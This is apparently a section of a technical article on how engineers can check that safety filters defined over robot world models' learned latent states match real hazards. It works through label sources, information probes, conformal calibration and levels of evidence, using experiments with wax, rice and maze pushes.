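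*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts while the robot works. After each action, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new observation. If the two differ by more than usual, the filter allows for a wider range of possible errors and uses the lowest safety value within that range. This should help in cases like the stiffer M&M's bag, if the bag's first movements differ from the prediction before anything spills. It would not help with the cart on the track, because the predicted and observed latent states match exactly until the cart runs off the end.

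## How can a safety rule stated over learned latents be validated?

A latent safety filter enforces a rule such as "never enter the unsafe region of the latent space". The rule protects people only if that region matches real danger. Nobody can check this by looking at a latent state, because it is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers whose meanings no engineer chose.

Engineers can instead split the match into separate claims and test each one. The table shows this for the robot that must lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passes 72°C.

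| Claim | How it could be false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | People labelled the wax by whether it looked melted | Compare the labels with a thermometer |
| The observation carries the information | An ordinary camera cannot measure temperature | Measure how much the images reveal about the labels |
| The latent state keeps it | The encoder discards the brightness of the infrared image | Change only the temperature and compare the latent states |
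| The failure classifier reads it | Training included too few examples of overheated wax | Count false-safe errors on new, labelled cases |
| The predictions preserve it | The world model predicts that lifting the pan heats the wax | Predict recorded runs and compare the results with what happened |
| The policy uses it | The filter detects danger but leaves the pan where it is | Run the whole robot and measure the real temperature |

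The last test covers every claim at once, but the others are still needed. A failure in it doesn't show which claim was false, a success may be luck, and running the whole robot risks the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

### Where the labels come from

Engineers use labels to train the failure classifier and to score it, so an error in the labels can go unnoticed at every later step. For the bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues labelled images by hand according to whether a spill was visible. In their simulation with blocks, they used each block's true angle, which the robot did not receive. For the wax, Kim and colleagues labelled a moment unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed a level equivalent to 72°C. For the rice, they recorded a spill when the camera showed more than five spilled grains.

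The main danger is labelling hazards using the same sensor that the robot observes with. Suppose a robot gets into 100 dangerous situations, its camera cannot detect 20 of them, and its filter catches the other 80. Somebody who labels the camera footage will find 80 dangerous situations and conclude that the filter caught them all. The true false-safe rate is 20%, and more footage will not reveal it. If Kim and colleagues had labelled the wax by whether it looked melted, the camera-only filter would probably have scored much better while letting just as much wax overheat.

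Engineers therefore need an independent measurement, at least during testing. A thermometer in the wax or a scale under the plate of rice would do. Even the infrared labels are approximate. If half the wax is at 76°C and half at 66°C, it is labeled "safe" because the average is 71°C.

A simulator supplies the true state, but people still have to define danger correctly. In the maze experiments, Mootz and colleagues trained their encoders and classifiers on labels that counted contacts during the braking after a push but not during the push itself. They corrected the definition before the final evaluation.

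### Labels, example images and physical quantities

A rule given as labels is fixed once training ends. If the robot's owner later wants to forbid something else, somebody has to label new examples and train a new filter.

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues let the user supply the rule as a photograph. To keep a robot from sweeping chocolates into one corner of a table, for example, the user provides a photograph of chocolates in that corner, and the filter steers the robot away from situations that resemble it. The filter judges resemblance using a small network, called a failure projector, that maps latent states so that similar failures lie close together. It treats a situation as a failure if its similarity to the photograph exceeds a threshold.

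The projector greatly reduced the filter's errors in a simulation where a car had to avoid a spot shown in an image. Without the projector, the filter classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe. With it, the figure was 8%, compared with 4% for a filter trained for a single fixed spot. On a real robot arm, the new filter also detected a forbidden region that three separately trained filters missed. That region lay between the ones those filters had been trained for.

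Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method explained below with the rice. They calibrated the simulated filter for three definitions of "too close": 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, but it still entered the forbidden area in 8% to 12% of runs. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but the filter applies the same threshold to its learned safety value, on the assumption that errors in that value are small.

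A photograph also does not specify which of its features matter. The picture could mean that chocolates must stay out of the corner, or that everything must. The researchers settled this in advance by training the projector on the objects' positions, so a rule about broken chocolates would probably not work. The method also assumes that the forbidden image was in the world model's training data. An ordinary photograph cannot express "hotter than 72°C", because pans at 65°C and 75°C may look the same.

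Engineers can also train a world model so that parts of its latent state correspond to physical quantities. Peper, Mao and colleagues argue for this in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) because ordinary latent states have no direct mapping to such quantities, which makes safety harder to verify. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes a model that learns from imprecise information about the physical state and partly known equations of motion. A monitor can then check predicted positions directly, for example to see whether a car will enter an occupied lane.

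A rule about physical quantities is the easiest to test. If a decoded temperature is always within 3 degrees of the thermometer reading, engineers can set the limit at 69°C, using the same kind of margin as the controllers described earlier. But decoding adds no information. A camera-only model trained to output a temperature would produce a number for every pan, and engineers would have to measure the errors to discover that the numbers were guesses. They also have to know in advance that temperature matters, whereas labels and images can cover harms that are hard to write down.

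### How much an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reveals about a safety label Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation. If 15% of moments are unsafe, it is

−0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.61 bits

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after looking. Mutual information is the difference:

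I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Calculating H(Y | X) requires P(Y | X), the true probability of danger given each image, which nobody knows. The researchers therefore train a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate it. If Q(Y | X) is the probe's estimate, its average log loss is

−E[log Q(Y | X)] = H(Y | X) + E[log(P(Y | X) / Q(Y | X))]

The last term is the cost of the probe's errors, and it cannot be negative. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of log(Q/P) is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P, which is log 1 = 0. The probe's loss is therefore at least H(Y | X), and so

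I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average log loss)

Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the probe can remove. In the example, a probe that gave every image a 15% chance of danger would have a loss of 0.61 bits and an information score of 0. Its accuracy would still be 85%, because it would label every image safe and 85% of them are.

Kim and colleagues' results for the wax show a similar contrast. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe moments and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

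| Observation | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

The information score clearly shows that the infrared camera was better than the ordinary one, whereas a developer who looked only at plain accuracy might decide they were nearly as good as each other. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers used only four of the 40 recordings in this test for evaluation.

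### Why a low score can mislead

The score can underestimate the true information, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. Kim and colleagues' probe is linear, so it bases its estimate on a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose danger arises when exactly one of two valves is open, and the latent state contains one number for each valve. The two numbers fully determine the label, but a linear probe will score 0 if all four combinations of open and closed valves are equally common.

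Kim and colleagues calculated the wax labels from the infrared images, so those images contain essentially all the information about the labels. A perfect encoder and probe would score 1, but the measured score was 0.801. The shortfall must come from the encoder, the probe or the small test set, so after a low score it is worth trying a stronger probe before buying another sensor.

A high score can also mislead, because it covers only the present moment. In the rice task, the ordinary camera scored 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see, but it could not show whether a bottle was about to spill. The touch sensor improved the predictions but scored only 0.221, so a developer who chose sensors by this score would have left it out.

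The world model that trained with infrared images but ran on the ordinary camera scored just 0.15, although its filter lifted the pan in every trial. The score measures only whether the robot can tell when it needs to respond, while the infrared training, as described earlier, improved how it responded. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether this improvement came from better latent states or better predictions.

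The score also doesn't measure how a missing quantity changes over time. In the cart study, Mootz and colleagues prove that this change can determine whether any guarantee is possible. A fixed margin can allow for a missing quantity that settles by itself. But no margin is large enough if the quantity can grow without limit, keeps making the system less safe, and leaves no trace in the latent states or commands.

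### Changing only the hazard

Engineers can test the latent state more directly by changing only the hazard. In the paired maze scenes, the two scenes differed only in the position of a block. For the ordinary world model, the latent states of a typical pair were about 80,000 times closer together than those of dangerous scenes from different pairs. The filter's decisions did not depend on the block's position, even when it correctly refused a dangerous push. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

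Engineers could run the same test outside a simulator, for example by filming a street with and without a dummy beside a parked van, or by heating two identical pans to 65°C and 75°C. But they have to choose which hazard to change, and the result applies only to that hazard.

With ordinary recordings, engineers can use a measure that Mootz and colleagues call overlap. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then find the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the dangerous action only by refusing all ten. With 100 groups of latent states, the overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate safety encoder. With 200 groups, it fell to 84–86% and 37%. Because overlap depends on the number of groups, a single figure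 means little, but the measure is useful for comparing encoders tested with the same number of groups.

A mathematical proof about the latent state also needs a margin for real states that share a latent state. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such a proof holds for the real system even if the latent model is slightly wrong. The cart study adds a margin for the shared states. Suppose an encoder gives the same latent state to wax at 65°C and wax at 75°C. A proof that treats the wax as 65°C will place it below the 72°C limit when it may be above, so the proof needs a further margin of 10 degrees. Engineers can calculate that margin only if they know the real temperatures, which again requires an independent measurement.

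### Testing the predictions

Kim and colleagues gave each world model three steps of a new recording, had it predict the next 16 from the robot's actions alone, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. On the wax task, the F1 score was 0.899 for the camera-only model, 0.943 for the model that had infrared only during training, and 0.986 for the model with infrared.

These scores treat "safe" as the outcome to detect, which inflates them when most outcomes are safe. Recalculating them with "unsafe" as the outcome to detect gives about 0.50 for the camera-only model and 0.87 for the model with infrared. Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes, so most of the difference comes from the camera-only model's false alarms.

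For the rice, the average scores were almost the same, 0.988 with only a camera and 0.991 with a camera and touch. Yet in the robot trials, the camera-only model badly underestimated the risk of many real spills. The published figures imply that the two models disagreed in only about 1% of the test cases, and that the model with touch was right in 75% of those. Most of the other cases were probably easy, because the rice had already spilled or the bottle was nowhere near tipping. A better test would concentrate on the moments just before a spill and report results for full and empty bottles separately.

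Wang and colleagues call a model's error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans the robot may use or which one ranks as safest. Wrongly predicting that lifting the pan will overheat the wax would count, because it can make waiting look like the better choice, but a blurred pan handle would not. To find such errors, engineers can compare the model's predictions for several actions from the same starting point, as well as for the recorded action.

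### Setting a threshold from 50 spills

Even a poor predictor can be part of a fairly safe filter if the threshold is strict enough. Conformal calibration is a way to choose that threshold. For each of the 50 spills in their test without interventions, Kim and colleagues recorded the highest probability of failure that the world model had predicted for the actions that caused the spill. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of action sequences that cause spills.

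Imagine a 51st spill produced in the same way. Its predicted probability is equally likely to have any rank, from lowest to highest, among the 51. If the threshold is the kth-lowest of the original 50 probabilities, the filter accepts the new sequence only when it ranks among the lowest k of the 51. The chance of that is k/51, so the requirement is

k/51 ≤ 0.12

The largest whole number that satisfies this is 6, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest probability, and the expected rate of accepted spills is at most 6/51, or 11.8%. The method in the paper's appendix gives the same threshold. It scores each spill as one minus its predicted probability and takes the score with rank ⌈51 × 0.88⌉ = 45, counting from the lowest. The 45th-lowest of the 50 scores belongs to the spill with the sixth-lowest probability.

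The threshold was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the camera-only model, which had predicted very low probabilities for several real spills. With these thresholds, as reported at the start, each filter allowed 14% of pours from filled bottles, but the camera-only filter allowed 18% of harmless pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%.

Both filters came close to the 12% target, though with 50 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. But calibration achieves the target rate however bad the predictions are. A filter that ignored its sensors and allowed 12% of pours at random would also meet the target, and the camera-only filter's results are hard to distinguish from that. To judge a calibrated filter, engineers therefore need to know how many harmless actions it blocks as well as its error rate on dangerous cases.

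### The limits of the 12% target

The 12% is an average over all the sets of 50 spills the researchers could have collected, some of which would produce a stricter threshold than others. For any one set, the true rate of accepted spills has a 90% chance of being between about 5% and 20%. To be 95% sure that their filter stayed within 12%, the researchers would have had to set the threshold at the second-lowest probability instead of the sixth-lowest, and the filter would then have blocked harmless pours even more often.

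The number of recorded failures also limits how low the target can be. With 50 spills, the lowest possible target is 1/51, or about 2%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 failures. Spilling rice that many times would be tedious. Hitting pedestrians to collect data would be unacceptable, so engineers would have to use simulations or dummies and then argue that these resemble real collisions.

An overall target can leave one type of hazard almost unguarded, as happened with the block in the maze. Engineers can instead calibrate for each type separately, but they then have to list the types and, with a 2% target, collect at least 49 examples of each.

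*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates several parts of the system instead of just the final threshold. It sets separate limits for the failure classifier, the world model's prediction errors and the region of latent space that the data covers. To bound the prediction errors over a whole plan, it divides the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. A rate of 10% over 20 steps leaves 0.5% per step, which takes at least 199 held-out examples to calibrate. Setting separate limits helps to locate errors, but the paper measures prediction error as a distance between latent states. As with the cart on the track, that distance can be small even if the encoder has dropped the hazard.

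### When conditions change

The ranking argument works only if the new case comes from the same process as the calibration data, a condition called exchangeability. If somebody fills the bottle with water, the new pour is no longer equally likely to take each rank, so the 12% bound no longer applies, and nobody could detect the change from the original 50 recordings.

In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car drove into a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in one competing filter kept giving similar outputs, so the filter did not detect the change in time and the car crashed. The paper's own filter, which adapts to its prediction errors, steered the car away. In another test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When its observations were delayed by two-thirds of a second, the paper's filter prevented twice as many failures as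 the best competing filter.

Their filter uses adaptive conformal inference, which widens the allowance for prediction error whenever an error exceeds it and narrows it slightly otherwise. Over a long run, the share of errors outside the allowance approaches a chosen target, here 20%, whatever the conditions. However, with the paper's settings, the share can differ from the target by up to 17/T after T steps. At 15 steps a second, this guarantees nothing during the first second and still permits a difference of 10 percentage points after 11 seconds, and a tomato can fall to the floor much sooner than that. The researchers also cap the allowance, and the guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

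### When the robot's own behaviour changes

A filter can make its own calibration data unrepresentative. After it overrides the robot, the robot may reach positions that never occurred in the recordings. The rice trials avoided this problem because each one ended at the first override.

Validation is harder when a planner searches for actions, because it may try many dangerous ones. If a filter accepts 2% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, a planner that tries 50 different dangerous shortcuts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random pushes and left a guarantee for a planner's proposals to future work.

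Retraining the robot's policy also changes the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every update breaks exchangeability, and widens the safety margin by the largest change in the errors that the update could have caused. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes a similar allowance and assumes that the change is bounded. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy can depart from one that is already safe, but its guarantee still requires the robot to keep encountering similar situations.

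The simplest approach is to test the robot, filter and fallback together as one system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with complete runs under the conditions of use. If k of N runs fail, its estimate of the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. When no run fails, this matches the zero-failure bound used for cars. The result covers errors in any part of the system, provided engineers judge failures by an independent measurement. They have to repeat the test whenever the policy or the filter changes.

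### Grading the evidence

Some of these tests support much stronger claims than others. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort such evidence into four levels by how close it comes to sustained real use.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether latent states and predictions are accurate | The camera's information score of 0.221 |
| Planning | Whether errors change which plans the robot allows or prefers | Whether the model ranks lifting the pan above waiting |
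| Behaviour | What happens when the robot acts | The 14% of filled bottles that each filter let pour |
| Operational | Whether safety lasts through long use, updates and degraded sensors | Whether the filter still works after a software update |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The survey also records separately whether each experiment tested the world model itself, a neighbouring component, or a whole system without isolating the world model's contribution. A robot that never hits anything provides behaviour-level evidence, but its world model could still be poor if an emergency brake was correcting the mistakes.

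Wang and colleagues recommend stating each result with its conditions, the model version, the measure used and the highest level of evidence reached. For the rice, such a claim might read: "In 50 trials with one arm, one kind of bottle and an unchanged pouring policy, the arm let 14% of filled bottles pour, which is behaviour-level evidence." This wording clearly limits the claim to that kind of bottle and that policy.

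Operational evidence is the hardest to find. None of the experiments with the wax, the rice or the maze followed a robot through months of use or a software update. Retraining an encoder can change what every number in the latent state represents. The camera-only filter's 2% threshold would then lose its guarantee, and the engineers would have to repeat the 50 rice spills to set a new threshold.
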